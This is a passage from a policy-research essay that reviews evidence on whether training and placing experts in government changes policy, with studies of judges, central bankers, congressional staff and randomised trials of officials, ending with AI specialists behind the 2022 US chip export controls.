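5. Graduates take posts in agencies, think tanks and congressional offices. They ask for the kind of analysis they were taught to do, which means that companies and campaigners who want a hearing have to hire analysts as well.
6. When the original rule goes, the posts and degrees remain, and the people who hold them tend to appoint successors like themselves.

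The central team can start small. Suppose a team of 10 reviews the plans of 20 agencies, and each agency hires three analysts to deal with the team. That creates 60 new posts, six times as many as the team itself has, for a total of 70. If people stay four years on average, about 17 or 18 posts fall vacant each year, which would be enough to justify a small master's programme.

The steps can fail if an agency hires a consultant to fill in the forms or gives the work to someone who is already overworked. The second and third steps also require compulsion, because few units would have adopted Hitch's methods if their budgets hadn't depended on it. An AI testing team that only publishes reports may therefore create little demand for people with its members' skills. If a finance or health regulator had to obtain and interpret test results before approving an AI system, both the regulator and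 the company seeking approval would need someone who understood them.

To spread through government, a method also has to be useful to many departments. Berman points out that macroeconomists, who study inflation and total output, arrived in Washington a generation before the microeconomists but had a narrower influence, mostly through advisers and the Federal Reserve. Their expertise was no use to an official planning a clinic. Some AI safety work, such as testing whether a system does what its supplier claims, could be useful in almost any department. Research on whether a future system might deceive its makers would probably be used only in one or two specialised offices.

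### Speed and permanence

The British monetarists in the table are mainly ministers and political advisers, so they were not an insider cohort in the usual sense.

| Condition | American Keynesians, 1934–46 | British Keynesians, 1940–47 | British monetarists, 1979–83 | American microeconomists, 1961–82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Met | Met | Partly met: ministers and advisers agreed, officials did not | Partly met: a shared method, but different aims |
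| Prepared programme | Partly met: spending plans | Met: a new way to plan the budget | Partly met: targets without a reliable way to hit them | Met: methods developed at RAND |
| Posts with authority | Partly met: spread over several agencies | Met: the Economic Section and the Treasury | Partly met: ministers, but not the officials who ran policy | Met: the Pentagon's budget, later antitrust |
| Political sponsor | Partly met: Roosevelt wavered and Congress resisted | Met: wartime ministers | Met: Thatcher | Partly met: McNamara and Johnson, then less reliable support |
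| Opening | Met: depression and war | Met: war | Met: inflation and an election | Partly met: new administrations, but no crisis |
| Staying power | Partly met: one advisory council | Met: about thirty years | Not met for the money targets | Met: offices, schools and guidelines |
| What followed | Some stimulus and a weakened employment law | New goals and instruments | New goals that lasted, instruments that mostly did not | New instruments, and a new goal in antitrust |

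The quick changes all needed a shock. The Treasury had kept Keynesian economists at a distance for years, but they had a new kind of budget within eighteen months of the outbreak of war. Thatcher's ministers announced their money supply targets within a year of the election. The microeconomists had no comparable shock, and it took them 21 years to get from Hitch's appointment to the 1982 merger guidelines. Their methods lasted well, though. The antitrust agencies kept the Herfindahl-Hirschman index when they rewrote the guidelines in 2023, even though their leaders thought the economists had gone too far.

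Whether a policy change lasted seems to have depended on whether the people who ran the policy day to day accepted it. British officials had accepted Keynesian budgeting by the 1950s, and American antitrust staff accepted economic efficiency, but Bank of England officials never accepted strict money targets. The economists who succeeded had a large advantage because their discipline was established, with departments in every university, and could supply hundreds of recruits once governments wanted them. A much smaller field might create a demand for specialists that it couldn't meet, and agencies would then fill the posts with people from outside it.

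An arrangement that protects one group of experts also makes things harder for the next. President Biden's appointees at the head of the antitrust agencies wanted to consider corporate power more broadly, and Berman saw them struggling to change organisations full of staff who thought in terms of prices and consumer welfare. AI safety researchers may meet the same difficulty in any agency that has to justify its rules by costs and benefits. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and prevent an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $10 billion and the rule easily passes. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $100 million and the rule fails. The economist reviewing the rule will want an estimate of that chance, but nobody can currently say which figure is closer.

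## Statistical studies of whether training changes official decisions

In Chile, Britain and the United States, politicians chose the economists and may have chosen people who already agreed with them, so it is hard to tell how much the training added. The effect of training is easier to measure when chance partly determined which officials received it. The best example is a study of American federal judges, who already had their jobs for life when they studied economics.

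### Economics lessons for federal judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an institute to teach economics to sitting federal judges. The judges took an intensive course of two or three weeks at a beachside hotel. The institute covered their expenses and let them bring their families. Much of the money came from large companies and conservative foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and liberals such as Paul Samuelson, though one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got harmless topics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties. Ruth Bader Ginsburg was among those who praised the teaching.

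Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They mainly compared judges who attended in one year with colleagues on the same court who attended in another, because judges who never attended already differed from those who did before the course, and the two groups' rulings were on different trends. All of the judges compared wanted to take the course at some point. The institute admitted them in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so slower applicants had to wait for a later session. Older judges tended to go earlier, but judges' party did not predict when they went.

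As an invented example, suppose Judge A takes the course in 1979 and Judge B, on the same court, takes it in 1984. Between 1978 and 1981, A goes from ruling against government agencies 60% of the time to 80%, while B goes from 60% to 64%. B's change shows what was happening to the court anyway, so the estimated effect of the course is (80 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 16 points. The full model does this for every judge at once:

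Y = (judge's usual level) + (court's level that year) + γ × (1 if the judge has taken the course, otherwise 0) + error,

where Y is a ruling and γ is the effect of the course.

The comparison also depends on trained judges continuing to get similar cases after the course. Federal courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and judges in the data heard no more economics cases after the course than before it.

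The table gives the main estimates for the first few years after the course. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the October 2024 manuscript.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | 6 points | 1 to 12 |
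| Length of sentence | 20% longer | 0 to 43% |

The language measure scores how close an opinion's words are to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The judges seem to have learned concepts more than methods, since they used no more statistical language than before.

The estimated effect on votes against agencies is probably too high. Across all judges and years, 87% of votes in these cases went against the agency, so a typical judge had room for a rise of only 13 points. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes were also shifting in the three years before they attended, which could mean that some signed up because their views were already changing. This early shift disappears under several reasonable changes to the model while the effect remains, but Ash and colleagues say they can't rule out that some judges signed up for this reason. The results for language and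 for agencies also weaken if each case counts equally, instead of each year a judge served. The sentencing result has no early shift and holds up under more of the checks.

Ash and colleagues also suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting among appeal judges since the mid-1970s. They multiply an estimated effect of 5 points by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of the 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate has a range of about −9 to 19, so the course's share could be from nothing to more than a third.

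Later analysis weakened some early claims about the course. A 2017 draft by Ash and colleagues reported that judges exposed to trained colleagues began to use more economic language. The 2024 manuscript finds little evidence of this, either across a court or within the three-judge panels that decide appeals, even though one trained judge makes up a third of a panel, a larger share than was enough to change volunteers' choices in the naming experiments described earlier. The 2022 draft by Ash and colleagues also reported laxer antitrust rulings, but the 2024 manuscript calls those results mixed, and its main antitrust test has only about 100 cases.

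The lessons may not have been the only thing that changed the judges. The institute also sent them material afterwards and invited them to further events. Among Republican appointees, those who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Attendees were also more likely to hire clerks from George Mason, the institute's law school. A program that copied the lectures without the follow-up might therefore have less effect.

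A short course changed the decisions of judges who were already in office and whom the institute had not chosen for their views, which is encouraging for AI policy. But a judge can act on a new idea in the next case, while a civil servant who comes back from a course on AI risk has to convince a superior first. Officials who decide individual cases at a regulator are therefore probably more like judges than policy staff in a ministry are. The source of the money is also a problem. The Washington Post reported in 1980 that the institute's 105 corporate donors almost always had a case before some federal judge, and a course for regulators that AI companies paid for would raise the same suspicion.

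### How selection imitates influence

Most studies of officials' education have no equivalent of the queue for Manne's course. A government picked the officials and knew what they had studied, which exposes these studies to the reverse causation described earlier. Either of two chains of events would produce the same statistics:

- Influence: economists take office → they recommend opening the economy → the government opens it.
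- Selection: the government decides to open the economy → it appoints economists to do the work → it opens the economy.

In the second chain, the economists could have stayed at their universities and someone else would have signed the decree.

Researchers often try to deal with this by comparing each country with itself over time. That removes lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of free trade, but not changes in what a government wants. Suppose a country elects a reforming president in 1990. She appoints three economists with American doctorates in 1991 and lifts currency controls in 1992. The economists came before the reform, as we would expect if they had influenced it, but only because a president can appoint people faster than she can rewrite financial law. Controlling for her party helps only if all presidents of that party want the same policies.

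Selection and influence can also both contribute to the correlation. A president may appoint economists because she already wants reform, then let them decide how far it goes. In that case the economists do affect policy, but the correlation overstates their effect. Statistics on appointments alone won't show by how much.

### Economists in finance ministries

From the 1970s onwards, many developing countries relaxed their capital controls, which limit how much money people and firms can move across a country's borders. In *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, the political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth coded the professional training of policymakers in developing countries to see whether it helped explain which countries relaxed their controls. He argues that one critical mechanism was the formation of a "coherent team" of economists who favoured open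 markets. Of all the statistical work on officials' education, this study comes closest to testing the effect of a group of trained experts inside government, because a lone minister with the right degree would not count as a team.

This evidence also has a serious selection problem, since a government that already plans to lift capital controls has good reason to appoint such a team. Outside pressure could also lead a government to do both. Pinheiro, Chwieroth and Hicks find that developing countries were more likely to open up if they had a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or if their economic competitors had already opened, and less likely if they had high public debt or a banking sector dominated by a few banks. A government that needs an IMF loan may well appoint economists the IMF will trust and remove its controls at the same time, without either step causing the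 other.

Peru and Colombia suggest that having officials with the right training isn't enough to determine later policy. Both had an elite of free-market economists, faced pressure from the IMF, and moved from a largely closed to a largely open capital account in the early 1990s. Their policies then diverged, which Leiteritz, in *Sustaining open capital accounts*, attributes to different relations between business and the state. Two countries can't prove much, but a prediction based only on officials' degrees would have been the same for both.

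In *Playing Favorites* (2014), Stephen Nelson studied whether officials' training affects how the IMF treats their government. He examined 486 IMF loan programmes from 1980 to 2000, together with biographical details of more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries. He used the biographies to estimate what share of each country's top economic officials held the free-market views common at the IMF. As that share rose, governments got better deals, judged by the number of conditions attached to each loan, its relative size, and how readily the IMF gave waivers to governments that had missed a condition.

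Nelson thinks the IMF favours people who share its beliefs. IMF staff have to judge whether a borrower will keep its promises, and they may find it easier to trust officials who reason as they do. But that trust may also be justified. If reform-minded governments appoint free-market economists and then keep their promises, the IMF has less need to impose conditions on them, and it would offer better terms even if its staff knew nothing about the officials' backgrounds.

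Nelson's measure also has weaknesses. A biography is only a rough guide to what someone believes, as the Chicago graduate who became a critic of Pinochet's policies showed. Nelson also assumes that the IMF's outlook stayed the same throughout. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (2024) argues instead that individual staff members' ideological biases materially shape their decisions. If so, a government's treatment would depend partly on which IMF official it dealt with.

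If Nelson is right, though, a cohort can be useful to a government without changing officials' minds. A public testing institute might get earlier access to a company's models because the company trusts institute staff who used to work there. That access would help the institute do its job, but the same ties might also lead to regulatory capture.

### Training and votes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its members are the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the president appoints, and the heads of its regional banks, whom the banks' boards choose. The committee should be a good place to look for the effects of education because it is small and its members' dissents are on record.

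*Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2023) studied the 130 people who served between 1960 and 2015 on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. It labeled members as "hawks", who give priority to fighting inflation, or "doves", who give priority to supporting growth and jobs. The labels came from an index that Istrefi had built from about 20,000 newspaper articles and market reports. The index classifies 39% of the members as consistent hawks, 30% as consistent doves and 24% as people who switched. The rest are unclassified.

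About half of the members had doctorates in economics. Bordo and Istrefi sorted their universities into "freshwater" departments, such as Chicago and others close to its thinking, and "saltwater" ones, such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, where Keynesian ideas were stronger. Most freshwater graduates were hawks. If training made no difference, a gap this large between hawks and doves would appear less than 1% of the time. Saltwater graduates tended to be doves or switchers, but the pattern was less clear. Among members without a doctorate, the type of university made no reliable difference.

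The pattern also appears in decisions. Bordo and Istrefi compared actual interest rates from 1987 to 2007 with a standard formula that predicts the rate from economic conditions. Rates tended to be higher than predicted when the committee had more freshwater graduates relative to saltwater ones. Freshwater graduates were also more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy. Members born during the Great Depression dissented more often in favour of easier policy than those born before or after it, so graduate school was evidently not the only influence.

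The newspaper labels are partly circular because journalists judge a member by personal background as well as by speeches and votes. A reporter may call someone a hawk because they studied at Chicago. The results on dissents and interest rates are better evidence because they don't depend on journalists' opinions. But dissents make up only 7% of votes, and about 40% of members never dissented.

Selection happens twice in this case, since students choose their universities and then somebody chooses the members. Bordo and Istrefi acknowledge that a student who already distrusts government spending may prefer Chicago. They cite a 1985 survey of graduate students in which everyone at Chicago agreed that inflation is mainly a monetary phenomenon, while 46% at Harvard disagreed. When one of the researchers went back to the same people about 15 years later, the Chicago graduates still held that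 belief most strongly. This shows that such views last, but not where they came from.

The appointments aren't random either. Democratic presidents mostly picked doves as governors, and some regional banks, such as Cleveland, repeatedly chose hawks. A regional board that wants a hawk may treat a Chicago doctorate as a sign that a candidate is one.

The committee's voting rules make it possible to avoid part of this problem. The head of the New York bank always votes, but the other eleven regional heads share four votes, which rotate each year in a fixed order. The mix of voters therefore changes every January for reasons unrelated to the economy or a president's wishes. Comparing decisions before and after a rotation would remove any influence from the timing of appointments, but it would not separate what members learned at university from what they already believed when they arrived there.

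### Congressional staff who change offices

Most AI specialists whom outside programmes place in government will be advisers and aides, with no vote of their own. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, tested whether such staff affect what politicians do. They used House employment records to find pairs of members where an important aide had moved from one member's office to the other's between Congresses, then checked whether the two members behaved more alike than their party, experience and other characteristics would predict.

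Members who had shared aides were more alike, but the similarity depended on the aides' jobs. Those who had shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, were more alike in how effective they were at getting legislation through, but this effect disappeared when the researchers also counted policy aides. Members were more alike in how they voted only when policy aides were included. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior staff run the office and negotiate with other offices, while policy staff advise on the hundreds of obscure votes that a member has no time to study. An AI specialist who wants to get a bill passed may therefore need to become a chief of staff, or befriend one, while a more junior specialist might still influence votes on technical amendments.

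Members who have employed the same aide may vote alike because aides look for bosses they agree with and members hire aides who suit them. An aide who leaves one cautious moderate will probably go to work for another, and the two would have voted alike anyway. Kingdon, who developed the idea of policy windows, at first used this explanation for why members' votes closely matched their staff's views, though he later conceded that staff might have more influence than he had thought. Montgomery and Nyhan adjust for many characteristics of the members, but they can't adjust for things that only the aide and the new boss knew about each other.

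Their result has also not held up well in state legislatures. In Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, members who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike, and by some measures they voted less alike. Aides may matter more in Washington, where members have less time and larger staffs, or hiring may explain more of the original result than it seemed to.

### What would escape selection

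These studies differ mostly in who decided which officials would have the training.

| Study | Who or what decided | How far selection could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges (Ash and colleagues) | The judges decided whether to go; the queue helped decide when | A little, if some went because their views were changing |
| Capital controls (Chwieroth) | Governments chose their own economists | Largely |
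| IMF loans (Nelson) | Governments chose the officials; the IMF set the terms | Largely |
| Interest rates (Bordo and Istrefi) | Students chose universities; presidents and bank boards chose members | Largely, except for changes due to vote rotation |
| House staff (Montgomery and Nyhan) | Aides and members chose each other | Partly, despite adjustments for members' characteristics |

Adding more countries or years to the weaker designs would make their estimates more precise but would not remove the problem. The evidence is therefore strongest for short courses and weakest for teams in office, although most placement programmes are trying to build such teams.

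Placement programmes could produce better evidence themselves by assigning specialists by lottery, or strictly in the order offices applied, with that order recorded. If 40 congressional offices asked for an AI specialist and a programme had only 20 to send, the offices still waiting would then provide a fair comparison at almost no extra cost. If the programme instead picked the most enthusiastic offices, any later difference in their bills and votes might reflect that enthusiasm rather than the specialists' work. With 20 offices in each group, only a large effect would be visible in one year, so several programmes would have to pool their results. They would also have to give up choosing the hosts they like best, which may be why few would volunteer.

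## Randomised trials of training and evidence for policymakers

A few researchers have avoided the selection problem by persuading governments to allocate courses, briefings or sets of contacts by lottery, but none of these trials randomly assigned new colleagues.

### A statistics course for Pakistani officials

Each year about 15,000 people sit the exam for Pakistan's elite civil service and about 200 get in. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Mehmood, Naseer and Chen worked with the academy that trains those who get in. They call the participants "deputy ministers", but these were new recruits who had not yet taken up their posts.

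In October 2020 each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook on how to tell causes from correlations, and a self-help book. A lottery decided which book they got, with better odds for the one they had chosen, and the researchers adjusted for that choice. Each recruit wrote one essay summarising their book and another on how to apply it at work. In March 2021 each group watched a lecture by an author of its book and discussed it online. The course counted towards graduation, and the best essays won shopping vouchers worth up to $150.

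On a five-point scale of importance, the econometrics group rated quantitative analysis about 1.5 points higher than the self-help group did. The econometrics group also scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own research methods exam. These results mostly show that they learned the material.

A test in May 2021 came closer to a policy decision. The recruits chose between installing computer labs in a small town's schools and treating the pupils for worms. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that anyone who wanted to please them would choose the labs. Then they showed everyone a randomised trial in which people treated for worms as children earned 13% more per hour up to 20 years later. Recruits in both groups had guessed a gain of about 5%. Among those who had studied econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the self-help group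 hardly reacted. Trained recruits who had expected a gain of more than 13% did not move towards deworming, which suggests that they were responding to the number and not just to the word "randomised".

Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in a presentation with the same title, add a result from the recruits' official duties. A year after the course, those who had taken econometrics were twice as likely to recommend public money for deworming, and recommended three times as much. The course made no difference to policies for which they had seen no trial evidence. This is the most relevant finding for training officials, but it needs some caution. Researchers register a trial in advance so that they can't pick the outcomes that happened to work. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered this one more than a year after the training ended, when, according to their entry, the funding data were already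 available. The registration also covers a second trial, which tests whether trained tax officers collect more tax. In January 2023 the team had the data from that second trial but had not analysed them.

Short courses can apparently affect behaviour outside the office too. In Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), *Altruism in governance*, the same team taught junior officials about the usefulness of empathy. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their own blood type.

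In Haas's terms, the econometrics course gave recruits shared tests of validity without a shared policy aim. That makes it more acceptable to a government than a course promoting a cause, but AI safety researchers might not like the results. After the course, recruits would pay a third less public money for correlational data. Much of the case for worrying about frontier AI rests on laboratory demonstrations, analogies and argument, because nobody can study a catastrophe with a randomised trial. Officials with this training might ask better questions about a company's safety tests, but they might also give less weight to safety researchers' warnings.

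### How Brazilian mayors used research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with Brazilian mayors, who control local taxes and primary schools, among other things, and can often change policy without anyone else's approval. In 2016, 1,818 mayors were due at a convention in Brasília, and a lottery picked 881 for an invitation to a 45-minute session on a cheap way to collect more tax. A presenter described trials in which reminder letters had made people more likely to pay, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points.

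Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest. Comparing them with all the other mayors would reintroduce selection bias, so the lottery supports only a comparison of everyone invited with everyone not invited. If the session affected only those who attended, a 10-percentage-point effect on them means a difference of about 0.379 × 10 = 3.8 points between the two groups, or roughly 33 extra municipalities out of 881. That is a very good return for a talk and a leaflet, but it would disappoint a funder who expected most invited mayors to change policy.

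Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist. Hjort and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because a third of municipalities already used the letters, and both mayors and their tax staff raised their estimates of how well the letters worked. They acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have done as well. The mayors' national association hosted the session, and the mayors may have trusted it more than they would have trusted a stranger presenting the same slides.

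In a separate experiment, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up some of their tickets in a prize draw to see the result of a real study. On average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. Most revised their estimates towards the study's finding, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies and reacted about equally to good and bad news.

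In Vivalt and Coville's (2023) experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, reported in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, participants changed their minds more when a programme had done better than expected than when it had done worse, and paid relatively little attention to how precise a result was. The policymakers among them also started out more optimistic about the programmes than researchers, and more certain, despite knowing them less well. The two studies used different people and questions, and Hjort and colleagues say their own test for this bias was not very precise, so the disagreement between them remains open.

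Precision ought to matter a lot. The standard rule for combining a belief with a new result is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (study's result − old estimate), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²).

Here s is the official's uncertainty and e is the study's margin of error, both as standard deviations. Suppose an official thinks a testing rule would prevent 10% of AI incidents, with s = 5 points, and a study then reports 30%. If e is 2.5 points, the weight w is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 26%. If e is 10 points, w is 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 14%. Someone who ignores the margin of error will reach the same figure in both cases. If officials discount bad news, specialists whose main job is to report that safeguards have failed will have a harder time persuading them than the presenter had persuading the mayors.

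### Researchers on call for congressional offices

A placement gives officials continuing access to a specialist, which a single briefing does not. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a weaker version of this in the US Congress and reported the results in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. Their service, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, coached researchers in dealing with legislators, asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, and arranged meetings with suitable researchers. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports demand for this kind of help in an earlier pilot, in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis.

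The trial covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. A lottery gave some offices the service in 2019, while the others received only publicly available research material. Over six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 mentioned research. Offices with the service were 23.3% more likely than the others to introduce at least one bill that mentioned research, but no more likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind. Their staff rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding on a particular policy or defending a position.

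Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research if it cited a finding or merely called for a new study. A better measure would be whether the research changed what the bill would do. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, report that over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But an office with good staff and a serious bill is more likely both to cite research and to get the bill passed, so adding citations to a hopeless bill may achieve nothing. Crowley's team also tested its own service, so an independent replication would be useful.

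Legislators might not choose placements first. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews with legislators about how to get more evidence into state health policy. The legislators supported policy fellowships, but all thought independent research agencies serving the legislature would have the most impact. These are opinions, and they may be better at judging what they would like to use than what would change their votes.

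### What cities did with their own results

In Brazil and Pakistan the researchers brought evidence to officials who had not asked for it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied officials who might be readier to act, because they had helped design the trials, which tested their own letters in their own cities. From 2015 to 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped American cities test new wording for letters, postcards and emails. One trial compared a simplified letter about unpaid traffic fines with the usual one. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked 67 departments in 30 cities what they had sent since the trials. In 20 of 73 trials, or 27%, the city had used the new version afterwards.

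They also asked 118 people, mostly academic researchers and specialists in such trials, to predict the results.

| Type of trial | Experts' prediction | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| New version did no better, or did worse | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Did better, but perhaps by chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Did better, and chance was unlikely | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| City had no such letter before the trial | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
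| City already sent a letter of this kind | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were far more likely to adopt the new version if they already sent a letter, but good results made little difference. If a city already sends a reminder about water bills, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the words takes an afternoon. With a new letter, someone has to take on the work every month. Almost all the potential benefit that cities missed was in trials of new letters, including two that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

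Existing letters were not randomly assigned, so cities may have cared more about the subjects they already wrote to people about. However, DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between trials within a single city, and for emails as well as paper. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the evidence had more effect on municipalities that were already sending taxpayers something, though they concede that another model could explain this.

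Evidence mattered once a city had decided to act. Of the six cities that tested several new versions and adopted one, five chose the version that had worked best. This is close to Kingdon's distinction between getting a subject onto the agenda and choosing among the alternatives. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt a successful letter, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom, which Löblová would probably call a lack of demand.

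An AI specialist in a ministry might therefore achieve more by adding three questions to a procurement form that every department already fills in than by designing an excellent new reporting scheme. On Hall's scale, adding the questions is at most a small change of instrument, and the new scheme is a larger one. Favouring existing routines seems to contradict Haas, who expected experts to have most influence where officials had no established practice. Both views may be right, because officials without a routine are easier to persuade but have nobody whose job is to keep the new practice going.

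Adoption may still depend partly on whether staff stay. Cities adopted 33% of the new versions when at least one staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when all of them had left. With only 73 trials, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the argument about staying power and gives reason to worry about fellows who leave after a year.

### From one official to a cohort

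These trials show that a few hours of teaching can change what an official believes, and that the change sometimes affects a modest decision a year or two later. They are much less informative about cohorts, partly because a good trial limits contact between trained and untrained officials, which would blur the comparison between them. The Pakistani academy told recruits not to discuss the course with colleagues, and the pandemic kept them in different cities. This made the comparison more reliable, but it also removed most of the mutual support and persuasion that could make a cohort effective.

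The trials also faced no organised opposition, because nobody lobbies against reminder letters. The American cities had settled legal and political objections before each trial began, yet adopted only about a quarter of the new versions. A rule that costs AI companies money would face lawyers, rival experts and politicians with other priorities. It might also get far more attention from leaders than a postcard about water bills, so its chances may be no worse, but these trials did not test that.

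Partisan disagreement adds a difficulty that the Brazilian mayors did not face, since they had no competing sets of studies on reminder letters. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis, published in *Science* in 2025, of policy documents from congressional committees and American think tanks. It found that Democratic and Republican committees cited very few of the same studies. A briefing that persuades one party's staff may therefore be dismissed by the other's because they don't trust the experts behind it.

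However, the trials don't rule out a larger effect from a cohort. A specialist who works in the office for two years can notice when a question comes up and answer it the same day, whereas the mayors had to rely on their memory of a talk.

### How to randomise the placement of AI specialists

A useful placement trial would need to separate the value of an extra worker, the value of expertise, and the value of having several experts together. The lottery suggested earlier could assign each office that applies to one of four groups: a waiting list, a capable generalist, one AI specialist, or three AI specialists on the same team. If offices with a generalist improved as much as those with one specialist, the benefit probably came from free labour. If three specialists together achieved much more than three times what one did alone, that would be the first direct evidence of a critical mass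 in government.

The organisers should group similar offices before the lottery, so that the keen ones don't all end up in the same arm of the trial by chance. They should also publish in advance the outcomes they will measure, which might include whether the office asks developers for test results, whether its staff can spot a false technical claim, and whether any new practice survives two years after the specialist leaves. People who don't know which offices had specialists should score the documents. The organisers should also check for capture by scoring whether decisions moved towards what the specialists' funders or former employers wanted. They should count every office in the arm the lottery assigned it to, even if the placement fell through, because offices where placements go ahead may differ from those where they don't, just as the mayors who turned up in Hjort and colleagues'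 study may have differed from those who didn't.

The largest practical obstacle is numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

offices, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that adopt some measure without and with a specialist. If a specialist raises that share from 30% to 40%, n is about 353. Two groups would need 706 offices, and Congress has only 535 voting members. With the 20 or so offices per group in the earlier example, the trial could reliably detect only a jump from 30% to about 70%. If half the placements fell through, the difference between the groups would shrink to 5 points and each would need almost 1,400 offices. Outcomes that every office produces often, such as briefing notes that a panel can score for accuracy, would need far fewer offices than a rare event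 like a new rule.

Specialists, especially good ones, would also talk to people in other offices. Offices without a specialist would then improve too, and the trial would understate the effect. Randomising whole agencies or state legislatures instead would prevent most of this, but there are only 50 American states, and a specialist in one state could still talk to people in another.

A lottery would also sometimes send a cyber security researcher to an office that wanted help with copyright. Organisers could reduce these mismatches by agreeing on acceptable matches first and drawing lots only among those. Security clearances would delay some placements by months. A foundation would have to explain publicly why it was running an experiment on a legislature, and programmes that already face accusations of buying influence might prefer not to. A government that ran the lottery for its own staff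 would avoid some of this suspicion, since civil services routinely assign trainees to departments.

Even a perfect trial would struggle to detect third-order change, which is a change in the aims of policy. The trial compares offices within one government, but those aims generally apply to the whole government. Suppose the specialists in 200 offices together convinced the prime minister to pace AI development. The offices without specialists would have to follow the new policy too, so comparing the two groups would show no effect.

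## Experts placed in Washington's AI policy posts, 2021 to 2026

Nobody has run such a lottery in Washington. AI specialists there have mostly entered government either by joining the White House staff when a new president took office or through fellowships, with a nonprofit paying their salaries. The appointees have the clearer result, an export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. It barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence that the department would normally refuse.

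### The think tank behind the chip controls

Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Two CSET researchers, Khan and Flynn (2020), argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China could not run advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that these countries should refuse to sell it to China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up, also recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report.

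By then many of these people were moving into the White House. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names five of them. Tarun Chhabra of CSET became senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president and coordinates the departments. Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, were directors for technology there. Matheny and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, also joined the administration. Khan later became the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI, according to IFP, the Washington think tank where he now works. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser for AI.

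The group fits the definition of an insider cohort fairly well. Its members knew one another and took office at about the same time, though their shared training came from working on the same subject for a few years rather than from a degree. Khan, for example, had studied physics and then practised intellectual property law.

Their position made up for their small numbers. The controls needed the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, and several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra brought them together. Specialists in a single department would have faced the vetoes described earlier, but Chhabra's team worked for the body that coordinates all the departments. They also didn't need Congress, because they relied on powers in existing law. A former Commerce official said they "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The Commerce Department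 issued the controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered public comments.

### What the rule took from their papers

Comparing the rule with what the researchers had published is a simple version of the scoring method that Christensen describes.

| Subject | What the researchers had proposed | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny it to China | Restricted it, normally refusing licences |
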